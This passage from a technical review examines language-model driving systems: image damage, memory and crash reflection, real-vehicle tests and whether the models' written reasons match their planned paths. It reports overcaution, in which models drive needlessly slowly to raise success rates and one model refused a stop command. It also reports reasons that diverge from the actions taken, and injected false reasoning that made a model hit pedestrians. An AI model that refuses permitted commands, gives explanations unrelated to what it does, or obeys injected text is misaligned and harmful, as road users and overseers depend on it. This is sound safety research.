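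A damaged prompt can also lead the model to produce no usable path. The usual collision rate leaves out these cases, which can make a failing model look safer. Liao and colleagues therefore calculate

(collision rate with damage ÷ normal collision rate) × (1 + share of invalid outputs).

Suppose that missing words raise a model's collision rate from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent and make 10 per cent of its outputs invalid. The collision rate rises by a factor of 1.5, and the correction for invalid outputs multiplies this by 1.1 to give 1.65. This correction is still fairly mild, since an invalid output leaves the car with no path to follow.

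### Fog, glare and missing images

A model may give the right answer about a damaged image without using the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) used their DriveBench benchmark to test 12 models on driving questions with 15 kinds of image damage, including fog, darkness and lost frames. When the images were damaged, people's scores on questions about the car's own next movement fell from 69.5 to 54.1 out of 100, while GPT-4o's fell only from 45.4 to 44.3.

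The researchers then replaced the images with black ones. On multiple-choice questions about how other road users were moving, GPT-4o answered 59.0 per cent correctly with the original images and 59.5 per cent with the black ones. The questions named the camera and the object's position in the picture, so a model could guess from the text. The largest Qwen2-VL model was worse at this, and its score fell from 60.0 to 23.5 per cent.

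The models seldom mentioned damage to the input unless the prompt did. When the question named the kind of damage, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9 points in fog and 13 in darkness. Xie and colleagues found that models then expressed more uncertainty and sometimes replied that they couldn't determine the answer. Such replies count as wrong in the test, although they may be the most useful ones available when driving a car.

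Newer models lose accuracy more clearly on some questions. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on images with artificial glare, fog, motion blur and partly blocked lenses. On questions about objects in nuScenes images, glare reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1 to 29.5 per cent, while fog reduced it only to 40.6. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, fell from 50.0 to 45.1 per cent with glare and to 43.6 with a partly blocked lens. Another driving model, DriveFusionQA, did slightly better with every kind of image damage than on undamaged images.

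Qwen's accuracy fell from 42.1 per cent on clear images to 29.5 per cent in glare, but its confidence did not fall with it. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply an average confidence of 91.6 per cent on clear images and 92.9 per cent in glare. A rule that slowed the car whenever the model was unsure would therefore have given little protection. A method that strengthens the relevant parts of an image raised Qwen's accuracy in glare by 5.4 points, but lowered that of another model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 2.4.

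These tests measure answers to questions, whereas *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) measured the paths a model planned. It tested Alpamayo R1, an earlier Nvidia model, on 1,996 recorded scenarios. The planned path was on average 2.00 m from the human driver's path with clear images, 2.09 m in dense artificial fog and 2.30 m with the strongest image noise.

Some individual plans changed more than these averages. The model's written explanation changed in 33.8 per cent of scenarios in dense fog and 52.7 per cent with the strongest noise. Across all eight kinds of damage, paths differed from the clear-image path by an average of 21.8 m when the explanation changed and 4.1 m when it stayed the same. The formula for this measure appears to combine all 64 points of the path. If so, 21.8 m corresponds to a typical difference of 21.8 ÷ √64 = 2.7 m per point, and 4.1 m to about 0.5 m.

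Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest using changes in the explanation as a warning while driving. But a car in fog has no clear image of the same moment to compare with. It would have to compare successive explanations, which also change when the traffic does, or run the model again on an altered copy of the image. Many warnings would also be false alarms, because Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted any changed word as a new explanation. In the dark images, 39.0 per cent of explanations changed, but the average distance from the human's path rose by only 0.05 m.

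### Wrong distances, missing hazards and local rules

Systems that describe traffic in text depend on accurate measurements too. The DiLu and RESPOND simulator trials took positions and speeds directly from the simulator. Mohammad and colleagues also gave their models exact values and list this as a limitation. Their closest test of missing measurements removed recent speeds and accelerations, and both models then crashed more often.

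A small error in position could have changed the review of DiLu's crash with vehicle 408, which was 0.34 m ahead of DiLu's car and moving more slowly. If a sensor had placed vehicle 408 half a metre further back, the text would have described it as 0.16 m behind and dropping further back, so GPT-4's time-to-collision calculation would have shown no danger.

RESPOND has a similar weak point at 30 m, because it treats a vehicle in its own lane as absent beyond that distance. If a stationary vehicle is 29 m ahead but the sensor reads 31 m, RESPOND changes that vehicle's cell to level 0. This error can prevent an exact match with the right memory or create one with the wrong memory.

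DiLu's scene description has no words for some hazards, such as ice, fog, a fallen load or a police officer directing traffic. The template in *SanDRA* (2025), another language-model driving system, has slots for the type of road and the weather. These slots help only if a sensor or person fills them correctly, and the model must still infer how the condition affects braking.

Gan, Dao and Zettsu (2025), in *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making*, tested the effect of adding the type of danger, such as a conflict with a merging vehicle, to the prompt. They used written descriptions of 1,000 near misses from dashcam videos and compared each model's choice with the evasive manoeuvre the human driver had made. The addition raised Gemma 2's accuracy from 89.3 to 91.8 per cent and Qwen2.5's from 87.5 to 89.8. Llama 3.3 gained 0.4 points and Phi-4 lost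 0.9. The descriptions already covered the event, and people had checked them, so the test shows the effect of a clearer label. Supplying a fact missing from the description could make much more difference.

There is even less evidence about other countries' rules. Mammen and colleagues tested five models on 1,000 French driving-theory questions, each with two to four possible answers. With clear images, the models answered between 45.5 and 55.8 per cent correctly. These scores are poor, but the study has no matching questions from another country, so it doesn't show that unfamiliar French rules were the cause.

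The nuScenes questions in the same study come from Boston and Singapore, where people drive on opposite sides of the road, but the published accuracies combine the two cities. Reporting the cities separately would be a useful first check. A stronger test would change only the local rule in the prompt and count how often the model changed its decision correctly.

### When the nearest memory is the wrong one

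A search for the closest memories can always return something, even when nothing in the memory is useful. Gan and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant cases by giving models either randomly chosen near misses or ones that resembled the test event and involved the same type of danger. They stored 900 events in the memory and tested the models on the other 100.

Without examples, Gemma 2 chose the human driver's manoeuvre in 90 of the 100 events. It matched the driver in 80 events with one random example and in as many as 94 with similar examples. Llama 3.3 fell from 91 matches without examples to 88 with one random example. Adding more random examples usually restored some of the lost matches, perhaps because a model is less likely to follow one bad example when others contradict it.

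DeepSeek-R1 performed worse with more examples, even when they were similar to the event. A developer who switched to this model and kept the old memory could therefore lose accuracy even if nothing was wrong with the stored cases. The number of examples is worth retesting whenever the model changes.

These random examples are a simple form of misleading memory, since a model may detect that they don't fit. A case that looks almost identical but differs in one important fact is harder to reject, and impossible to reject if the text leaves out that fact.

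### A following distance from dry road to ice

Suppose, for example, that DiLu's car is following another at its preferred distance of 30 m, with both travelling at 20 m/s. The front car brakes to a stop, and DiLu's car starts braking one second later. On a dry road, both cars can slow down at 7 m/s², so each travels 20² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 29 m, while braking. DiLu's car also travels 20 m before it brakes, so a gap of 20 m is enough and the 30 m gap leaves 10 m to spare.

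Suppose the road is icy and the front car has winter tyres, so it can brake at 2 m/s², while DiLu's car can brake at only 1 m/s². The front car stops in 100 m. DiLu's car needs 20 + 200 = 220 m, so the safe gap is now 120 m. If it follows at 30 m, it hits the front car after about seven seconds, while travelling about 8 m/s faster.

The old distance will sometimes still prevent a crash on ice. If both cars brake at 1 m/s², their braking distances are equal and a 20 m gap is again enough. DiLu could complete many icy drives at a distance of 30 m and store decisions from them as good examples before the first crash.

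Until the front car brakes, the scene text for the icy road can be identical to the text for a dry one, with the same positions, speeds and accelerations. The search would then find a dry-road case with a perfect similarity score. GPT-3.5's prompt would contain that case and no sign of ice, so keeping its distance at 30 m would be a reasonable response.

After the crash, GPT-4 would receive the same incomplete description. It might correctly recommend braking earlier, but the software would store this advice under a description that also fits dry roads. The software could later retrieve the advice on a dry road and make the car brake unnecessarily. The prompt could even contain two cases with the same description but opposite decisions, and no explanation for the difference.

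The record may still contain evidence of a slippery road, since a car that brakes hard but decelerates at only 1 m/s² is probably on one. DiLu's text includes acceleration, so a reviewer given several consecutive decisions might detect this. However, DiLu gives GPT-4 only one decision to review, whereas LeapAD gives its reviewer ten samples.

RESPOND's software has the same 30 m limit. On ice, where the safe gap is 120 m, a car braking 60 m ahead is already dangerous, but its cell in the grid is 0. After a crash, GPT-4o could attach "decelerate" to that grid, which also describes an empty dry road. Reflection can change the action stored for the grid, but not the limit that made the two scenes look alike.

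### Which of these failures reflection could repair

Reflection is most likely to work when the memory has no suitable case but the scene description contains every relevant fact, because the correction then fills a gap. RESPOND's partial patterns prevented nearly all repeat crashes after changes in the number of lanes or traffic density, which suggests that reflection can help when the software recognizes the danger again. DiLu's 35 per cent on the five-lane road doesn't measure this kind of learning, because Wen and colleagues tested it there without further optimization. Letting it review its crashes on the new road and then testing it in fresh traffic would show how quickly it adapts.

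A misleading memory is harder to repair because adding a correct case leaves the old one in place. The system would need to record which examples were in the prompt before each failure, then remove or narrow those that repeatedly led to bad decisions. LUNA-AD's reviewer can't do this because it doesn't receive the retrieved examples. Even a reviewer that did could only distinguish cases whose descriptions differ. It could separate a safe lane change at 60 m from an unsafe one at 6 m, but not a dry road from an icy one if the text described both identically.

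New examples can counteract a wrong fixed instruction, but they don't correct it. In the prompt by Anvar and colleagues, speeding up counts as safe enough when the time to collision is above 3 seconds, a limit that may be too short on ice. None of the reflection systems described here rewrites its main instructions after a crash. An engineer could change the limit or insert the local traffic rules before the first crash.

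Reflection can't supply a measurement that the car doesn't have. After a collision in fog, RESPOND's reviewer would receive the state of the vehicle that the car hit, even if the camera had missed it, and could then identify the danger correctly. But on the next foggy drive, the camera might miss a vehicle again, and the road would look empty. A stored instruction to slow down on every road that looks empty might prevent the crash, but it would also slow the car on roads that really are empty. A sensor that works in fog, or a reliable warning that the image is poor, would let the system tell those roads from ones that only look empty.

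## What the driving behaviour and the written reasons reveal

A car can achieve a high success rate by handling traffic well or by driving too slowly to meet much of it. Its speed and lane changes help to distinguish the two. The model's written reasons may help too, provided they explain what it actually did.

### Few collisions at low speed

Anvar and colleagues measured all of this except the reasons, because they prompted the models for only an action number. They tested Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, which are small enough to run on a single graphics card, without memory or reflection. They instructed the models to put safety first, to drive at about 30 m/s when that is safe, and to change lanes only if doing so clearly improves safety or avoids slower traffic. The models were also allowed to slow down when unsure. The table compares the two models with the study's reinforcement learning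 agent, with 100 drives per row.

| Road | Driver | Success rate | Lane changes in 100 drives | Speed score (average speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Reinforcement learning | 89% | 447 | 0.68 (26.8 m/s) |
| | Qwen | 87% | 6 | 0.23 (22.3 m/s) |
| | Gemma | 91% | 0 | 0.07 (20.7 m/s) |
| Motorway, reduced version | Reinforcement learning | 79% | 361 | 0.64 (26.4 m/s) |
| | Qwen | 72% | 3 | 0.26 (22.6 m/s) |
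| | Gemma | 94% | 0 | 0.05 (20.5 m/s) |
| Motorway with a merge | Reinforcement learning | 73% | 107 | 0.74 (27.4 m/s) |
| | Qwen | 31% | 1 | 0.56 (25.6 m/s) |
| | Gemma | 75% | 0 | 0.14 (21.4 m/s) |

Gemma never changed lanes in 300 drives. It had its best success rate, 94 per cent, at its lowest speed, while Qwen had its worst success rate at its highest speed.

Anvar and colleagues attribute part of this to the simulator. Faster vehicles move ahead of a slow car, which leaves it with fewer vehicles to hit. Suppose a car ahead travels at 23 m/s. In 40 seconds, it would move 92 m further ahead of a car averaging 20.7 m/s, which was Gemma's average on the motorway. A car averaging 26.8 m/s would close 152 m on it in the same time, and would have to brake or overtake.

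The study did not test a car that simply slows down and stays in its lane. If that car also succeeded in about 90 per cent of drives, we could infer little about Gemma's judgement from its result. The reinforcement learning agent also slowed down as it learned, but it lost less speed than Gemma relative to its gain in success rate. Between 20,000 and 50,000 training steps, its success rate on the motorway rose from 63 to 89 per cent, while its average speed fell only from 28.3 to 26.8 m/s.

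Anvar and colleagues also print three situations with the action that they think a person would most likely choose.

| Speed | Time to collision: left, own, right lane | A person's likely choice | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 2, 6, 3 seconds | Accelerate | Keep speed | Keep speed |
| 28 m/s | 5, 8, 6 seconds | Keep speed or accelerate | Keep speed | Accelerate |
| 22 m/s | 1, 1, 4 seconds | Change lane right | Decelerate | Decelerate |

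In the first situation, neither model followed the request for 30 m/s, although their own lane was clear by the prompt's standard. In the third, the prompt recommends changing lane, but braking is easier to defend because a time to collision of 4 seconds doesn't rule out a car alongside at the same speed. GPT-4's calculation for vehicle 408 could have missed the same danger. Three situations judged by the researchers themselves are also weak evidence of what people would do.

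Anvar and colleagues suggest that small models either can't use the times to collision properly or default to caution. The prompt may also contribute, since it treats slowing down as acceptable and discourages lane changes. They used only one prompt for driving, so they can't separate its effect from the models' own limitations.

Poor speed choices can also disrupt other traffic without causing a collision. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) simulated 22 cars on a 230 m circular track. A language model adjusted each car's target speed every half second, and separate software prevented collisions. The models wrote careful assessments of speed, gap and brake lights, yet their choices kept diverging and stop-and-go waves formed. At this density, waves appeared once language models controlled about 23 per cent of the cars, but none appeared at less than half the density.

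### How crash reviews could add to the caution

If only collisions trigger reflection, a cautious model could become more cautious. After a crash, the obvious correction is to go slower. When GPT-4 reviewed the crash shown in the DiLu paper, it recommended braking, and for the one in the LeapAD paper, it concluded that the car should have stopped. A safe but needlessly slow drive triggers no review, and the loop has no step designed to teach the model that it should have gone faster. DiLu may even store some of the decisions from such a drive as good examples.

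If 5 of the 20 cases in a memory recommend slowing down, and ten crashes each add another such case, the share rises from 25 to 50 per cent. If the search ignored the decisions, a prompt with three examples would then contain 1.5 of these cases on average instead of 0.75. The success rate might also rise, because a slower car meets less traffic.

None of the studies discussed here has measured whether this happens. A test would repeat the same traffic after each round of reflection and record speed and needless braking as well as collisions. It would also need a second memory for comparison, one that grows by the same number of ordinary cases.

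The nearest evidence comes from another experiment by Anvar and colleagues, in which a language model helped to train the reinforcement learning agent. The model rated each action from 0 to 10, based on the car's speed and time to collision before and after the action, and software added this rating to the agent's usual reward. The language model took no part in the test drives. On the reduced motorway, training with Qwen's ratings lowered the agent's speed score from 0.64 to 0.26 and raised its success rate from 79 to 89 per cent. With Gemma's ratings, the speed score fell to 0.22 and the success rate rose to 91 per cent.

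So training a driving agent on a language model's judgements can make it cautious, but doesn't always. When Qwen's scores made up half of the reward instead of being added to it, the agent's speed score was 0.73 and it succeeded in only 57 per cent of drives.

Newer systems and tests already penalize excessive caution. LUNA-AD also reviews stalls, and nuPlan and NAVSIM scores fall when a car makes too little progress. But these measures resolve the problem only for a car that has almost stopped. A car driving at 20 m/s where 30 m/s would be safe is far above LUNA-AD's stall threshold, and a low progress score doesn't change a system's memory unless it triggers a review.

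Memory can make a car less cautious if delay counts as a failure. In LimSim++, running out of time counted as a failure, and the experts' corrections taught GPT-3.5 not to wait needlessly at a junction. But if slow driving triggered a review and the scene text omitted ice, the reviewer might recommend speeding up when the car was right to go slowly.

The written reasons sometimes show where the caution comes from. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran Nvidia's Alpamayo v1.5 on an empty suburban road in CARLA. The model wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it did not finish the route in any of the four trials. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with text that told it to accelerate, it finished every time. A reviewer who read the original text would have had a good chance of finding the problem.

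### Changing the reasons while the scene stays the same

A model's written reasons can agree with its actions even if the reasons have no effect on the actions. Given an image of a red light, a model may write that it should stop, while the part that plans the path reacts directly to the image. To find out whether the text affects the path, researchers change the text, keep the scene the same and compare the planned paths.

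In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) first removed parts of the training data. They trained versions of one model on about 50,000 nuPlan scenes and tested them on 14 types of scenario, with 200 of each. "Motion data" here means a text description of the car's current state, recent movement and route.

| Version | Closed-loop score over 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| Images, motion data and reasoning | 92.4 |
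| Images and motion data, no reasoning | 92.6 |
| Motion data only | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning, no motion data | 79.2 |

Song and colleagues then replaced the decision in the full version's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The score fell only to 92.2. They conclude that the reasoning is a by-product and that the model plans mainly from the motion data.

That fits their results, but reasoning had little chance to help in this test. A model with no view of the road did as well as the others, so three seconds of driving in these scenes must depend mostly on how the car was already moving. Reasoning might matter more in scenes where the car has to detect something. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia's paper on the predecessor of Alpamayo v1.5, reports such a gain on difficult recorded scenes. The best of six planned paths was on average 0.87 m from the human driver's path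 after training with written reasons, and 0.99 m after training on paths alone. The two models were trained separately, so the gain may come from the training rather than from the text the model writes while driving.

Nguyen and colleagues edited the text in three trained models. One was ORION, which writes a scene description, a list of important objects and a driving decision before it plans a path. On an empty road, they repeatedly inserted a text that ORION had written while braking. This shortened the path planned for the next three seconds in 81.9 per cent of steps, by 0.44 m on average.

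The effect did not depend on the meaning of the text. With the words in random order, it was almost identical, at 81.4 per cent of steps and 0.43 m. Repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect, at 0.85 m. An instruction to accelerate made the car brake more.

Alpamayo v1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. False text about a stopped car on the empty road shortened its planned path, and text telling it to accelerate lengthened it. After 5.9 seconds of driving with the false text, the model had covered 20.1 m less than usual.

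This influence can be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. Alpamayo v1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. It had always stopped for both when it used its own reasoning. Even with the inserted text, it stopped for a car that blocked the lane. CARLA's images differ from the real recordings Nvidia used in training, which may have weakened the model's vision and made it rely more on text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat these effect sizes as upper limits.

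In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on real recordings. They deleted each model's reasoning or rewrote its decision, for example from passing a truck on the left to passing it on the right. The table gives the average change in the planned path. The two middle columns subtract the change that a harmless paraphrase caused.

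| Model and recordings | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo v1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

ORION and AutoVLA reacted more to missing text than to a changed decision, and the two Alpamayo models did the reverse. The results for ORION and Alpamayo v1.5 agree with what Nguyen and colleagues found in CARLA.

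Manalu and colleagues call the text's influence weak because even the largest effect of rewriting the decision was only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh, since a model without camera input may plan almost any path. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo v1.5's path 2.09 m more than paraphrasing it did, which is enough to matter when passing a parked truck. It would be better to compare the shift with how far the path would have moved if the model had followed the new text exactly.

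A single-scene test in *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) conflicts with these two studies. The researchers gave Alpamayo v1.5 reasons that called for contradictory manoeuvres, and its path stayed the same whichever of its inputs they hid. One scene is weaker evidence than the 349 recorded events in Manalu and colleagues' test, but it is unclear why the results differ.

Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models 7,285 questions about cause and effect on the road, such as whether a car would still have moved off if the light had been red. Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan noticeably better paths (correlation −0.1). With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the two abilities may still be related.

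### How often reasons and actions agree

Manalu and colleagues also left the text unedited and checked whether the path ended on the side the text named. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. The rates for Alpamayo v1.5 (71 of 155) and Alpamayo-R1 (59 of 121) were close to chance. The check may misjudge small movements. If a car edges left within its lane on a right-hand bend, its path may still end on the right.

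AutoVLA's text therefore described its path well, although rewriting the decision changed the path little. Alpamayo v1.5's text influenced its path more but predicted the path's direction poorly.

Timing can also make the text and the driving disagree. Nguyen and colleagues found that when Alpamayo v1.5 approached a stopped car in its lane, its text and speed agreed in only 13 per cent of the stretch from 20 to 10 m away. The model had braked early and was already crawling, but it kept writing that it should slow down.

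Nvidia's researchers used agreement between the model's written reasons and its planned path as a training reward. Their software converts the path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and uses fixed rules to extract the intended action from the text. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the software can't interpret the text. *Alpamayo-R1* gives these results for a small version of the model. Another model graded the quality of the reasons from 0 to 5.

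| Training | Quality of reasons | Agreement | Distance from human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With a reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With a further reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good reasons made them more convincing but less likely to match the driving. The reward for agreement reversed the decline in agreement, though some of the rise to 0.85 may come from text that was easier to parse with the rules.

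Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tested their model, which writes a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then plans a path. After imitation training, the text was often wrong about the road, and the path often departed from the text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the agreement between steps on about 20,000 German scenes. The description matched the scene in only 48.0 per cent of cases, and the justification fitted the description in 68.5 per cent. The manoeuvre fitted the justification in 95.1 per cent of cases, but the path fitted the manoeuvre in only 60.1 per cent and the justification in 43.2 per cent.

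Foutter and colleagues then trained a second model to detect such mismatches and used its output as a reward. The share of paths that fitted the justification rose to 71.1 per cent. The detector had learned from Gemini's own judgements, so this test probably favours it. In 66 scenes with an artificial hazard, such as a falling cyclist, the new model gave suitable reasons and a matching path in about five (7.6 per cent), compared with about three (4.6 per cent) for the best comparison model. In one scene, a version trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for the cyclist and then sped up.

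*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explores a monitor that would check for such mismatches while the car drives. Priyadershi and Frtunikj proposed using changes in the explanation as a warning. This may be useful even if the explanation doesn't control the car's path, because severe image damage could disturb both the explanation and the path.

### What a crash review can learn from the reasons

DiLu's reviewer looks for the cause of a crash in the driver's written reasoning. If the driver wrote that it would slow down and then accelerated into a cyclist, that reasoning contains no mistake. But DiLu prompts GPT-4 with the claim that there must be one, so GPT-4 would probably rewrite sound reasoning. A mismatch monitor could prevent this by reporting that the action didn't follow from the reasoning.

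The problem may be smaller in DiLu than in the models tested here. Those models turn text or internal signals into a path, and Foutter and colleagues often found disagreement at that step. In DiLu, GPT-3.5 only has to end its reasoning with an action number, which controllers then carry out. The number will usually fit the text before it, but this doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 chose the action for the stated reason. It may have copied the manoeuvre from a retrieved example and then written an argument for it.

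After every crash, researchers could test whether the model's stated reason decided its action. Before colliding with vehicle 408, GPT-3.5 called the distance to that car "appropriate". Researchers could replace this sentence with the statement that the two cars were side by side, remove everything after it and let GPT-3.5 continue from there. If it still changed lanes to the right, its misjudgement of the distance did not decide the action. None of the papers discussed here on driving systems with reflection reports such a test.

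A correction may help even if the diagnosis is wrong, because a stored case also contains a scene and a better action, which the driving model can copy. The wrong diagnosis would do harm in scenes that differ from the crash. If GPT-3.5 moved right mainly because its examples favoured lane changes, a corrected sentence about vehicle 408 might keep the model from moving into a car alongside, but the model would still leave its lane without a good reason whenever the next lane looked clear.

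## Tests on recorded traffic and real vehicles

Some groups have worked out what these systems would have done in recorded traffic or have let a model influence a real vehicle. Very little of this work concerns reflection. In most of the tests, the system had no lessons from crashes, because the researchers had left them out or had never planned to collect any.

### Fifty-three recorded lane changes

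Chen and colleagues tested RESPOND on HighD, a collection of vehicle movements filmed by drone above German motorways. They found 53 lane changes that left the car behind in the new lane with a time to collision below 4 seconds. They rebuilt each scene just before the driver began to change lanes and let RESPOND choose an action instead. They write in their abstract that RESPOND's decisions "reduce subsequent risk" in 84.9 per cent of these scenes, or 45 of 53.

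Despite that wording, no one calculated what would have happened next. Human experts looked at the scene, the driver's and RESPOND's actions, the risk values and a replay of the video, then judged which action was safer. They preferred RESPOND's action in 45 cases and the driver's in 3, and rated the two as comparable in 5.

A calculation would have been difficult because recorded traffic doesn't react to a changed decision. If RESPOND stays in its lane, the car behind may still brake for a cut-in that no longer happens. Researchers would have to replace that car's driver with a simulated one, and the result would depend partly on how the simulated driver behaves.

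The choice of scenes also favours RESPOND. All 53 were included because changing lanes turned out to be dangerous. A program that always answered "stay in lane" would have avoided all of these conflicts, and experts who had seen the video would probably have rated it safer most of the time. Chen and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a program. A fairer test would include lane changes that went well, so that a system would score lower for cancelling them.

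RESPOND's prompt contained the risk values, and the experts saw them too, so the experts would tend to favour an action chosen to keep the values low. Without the values in the prompt, the share of decisions rated safer fell to 72.6 per cent. The values may have helped the model recognize danger, or they may have helped it choose what the experts were likely to prefer. The 72.6 per cent figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 53 scenes (38 would be 71.7 per cent and 39 would be 73.6), so it may be an average over several runs or reviewers.

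Chen and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in RESPOND that real traffic exposed. Its instruction to match the average speed of surrounding traffic sometimes led it to accelerate in a dangerous scene because the other cars were unusually fast. Its risk calculation also relies mainly on each vehicle's front point, so it doesn't fully account for a truck's length. A stored correction could discourage accelerating in similar scenes, but it couldn't fix how the risk calculation handles truck length.

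RESPOND ran zero-shot in this test, with no stored cases. The 84.9 per cent therefore measures how experts rated a language model with risk values and rules, and it provides no evidence about memory or reflection.

### A campus drive with a person at the wheel

The LUNA-AD paper also includes recordings from a car with six cameras that a person drove around a college campus. Yao and colleagues gave two-second video clips from the drive to their large models. In the first of the two episodes they describe, a sedan pulled out of a parking area onto a road without lane markings. The models gave a probability of 0.802 to continuing slowly straight ahead and 0.198 to steering slowly to the right, which is what the human driver did. In the second, the car was approaching a left turn, and the models gave 0.901 to turning slowly and 0.099 to stopping.

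These are case studies of two selected episodes, so they can't provide a success rate, and the models didn't control the car. The decisions came from GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Pro, which in this version replaced the DeepSeek models that wrote LUNA-AD's demonstrations. The tests didn't use the small driving model or the reflection system.

Yao and colleagues tested the same version on 300 recorded nuScenes frames. Its preferred action matched the human driver's in 65.0 per cent of frames, compared with 59.7 per cent for a single answer without voting. One of its three most probable actions matched in 78.3 per cent. These are the best results from five randomness settings. A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, since a scene may allow several safe actions.

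### Language models in moving vehicles

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, installed a model with memory and about 9 billion parameters in a Lexus RX450h. They tested it on a track at up to 50 km/h, always with a person in the driver's seat. The model received a camera image and a spoken request, such as "go faster" or "I feel uncomfortable", and changed six settings in the software that controls speed and steering, but it did not choose the manoeuvre.

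After a trip, the person could comment on the drive. The system stored the comment with the request, the scene and the settings, and retrieved it when the same person made a similar request. This memory resembles DiLu's in form, but it holds people's preferences instead of lessons from crashes.

Three people tested the car and took over in 6.67 per cent of trips with the memory, 24.44 per cent without it and 44.44 per cent with the standard controller settings. These rates fit 3, 11 and 20 takeovers in 45 trips each, which would be five requests from each person for each of three manoeuvres. If all trips were independent, a difference as large as 3 versus 11 would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The uncertainty is greater than that suggests, because trips by the same person have a lot in common.

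The result suggests that retrieved text can change how a real car drives in ways that people notice. It doesn't show that the car became safer, since a person may take over because the ride is uncomfortable. In a separate test of lane changes, the on-board model left a slightly smaller margin than the standard settings, with a time to collision of 2.15 seconds compared with 2.44. *LLM4AD* (2024), a longer review, repeats the takeover figures, so they aren't evidence from a second trial.

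Two other papers report tests with small robot cars. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025) includes a demonstration in which a model detected that the car had crashed, made it reverse and let it continue. The demonstration doesn't test whether the car would avoid the same crash next time. In *RobotxR1* (2025), a model adjusted the controller of a one-tenth-scale racing car after instructions such as "Drive smoothly at 2 m/s". Its average delay was about 8.3 seconds, during which a car moving at that speed would travel about 17 m.

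In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken requests into vehicle commands. They gave 30 spoken commands to each of four models in a test environment, with the system's memory switched off. Most of the models were too slow for safe steering, and one refused an instruction to stop. The researchers link the refusal to training that makes general-purpose models decline requests too readily. They designed the test to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they would occur on the road.

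### A van that learned from simulated failures

The vehicle trial most relevant to learning from failure used retraining instead of written reflection. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, simulated scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. After each round of training, they measured how often the model failed at different levels of difficulty and generated more scenes at the levels where it failed most. A rule-based expert supplied the correct driving, so no language model had to explain the failures or propose corrections.

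Three versions of ReCogDrive, a vision-language-action model, then drove a Ford E-Transit van in an empty parking lot. One version had trained on fixed views of the simulated scenes, and another had also trained in a simulator where its driving affected what it saw next. In each test, a rope pulled a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked vehicle. A run counted as a safe passage if the safety driver didn't have to brake to prevent a collision.

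| Version | Safe passages in the van | Median speed when the dummy appeared | Safe passages in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 5 | 3.98 m/s | 15.3% |
| Trained on fixed views | 4 of 5 | 2.87 m/s | 42.9% |
| Also trained in closed loop | 2 of 5 | 4.36 m/s | 85.9% |

The improvement from one safe passage to four is encouraging, but a difference at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 21 per cent of the time. None of the versions brought the van to a full stop. The version that did best in simulation did not do best in the van. Luo and colleagues suggest that its closed-loop training put too much weight on the first point of each planned path, because the simulator carried out only that point before moving to a new plan.

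When the dummy first came into view, the best version's median speed was already down to 2.87 m/s, below its median lowest speed of 3.91 m/s in runs without a dummy. Until then, the two situations should have looked the same to the model. The model may have responded to something else in view, such as the rope, or the runs may have differed by chance.

In one of the simulator experiments, Luo and colleagues used training data that paired every scene containing a pedestrian with a matching scene without one. When they left out the matching scenes, the collision-free rate rose from 75.1 to 94.4 per cent, but the score for progress on roads without a pedestrian fell from 0.669 to 0.224. The model had learned to brake whether or not there was any danger. Reflection that adds to memory only after crashes could have a similar effect, because the memory would also lack matching examples of when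 it is safe to continue.

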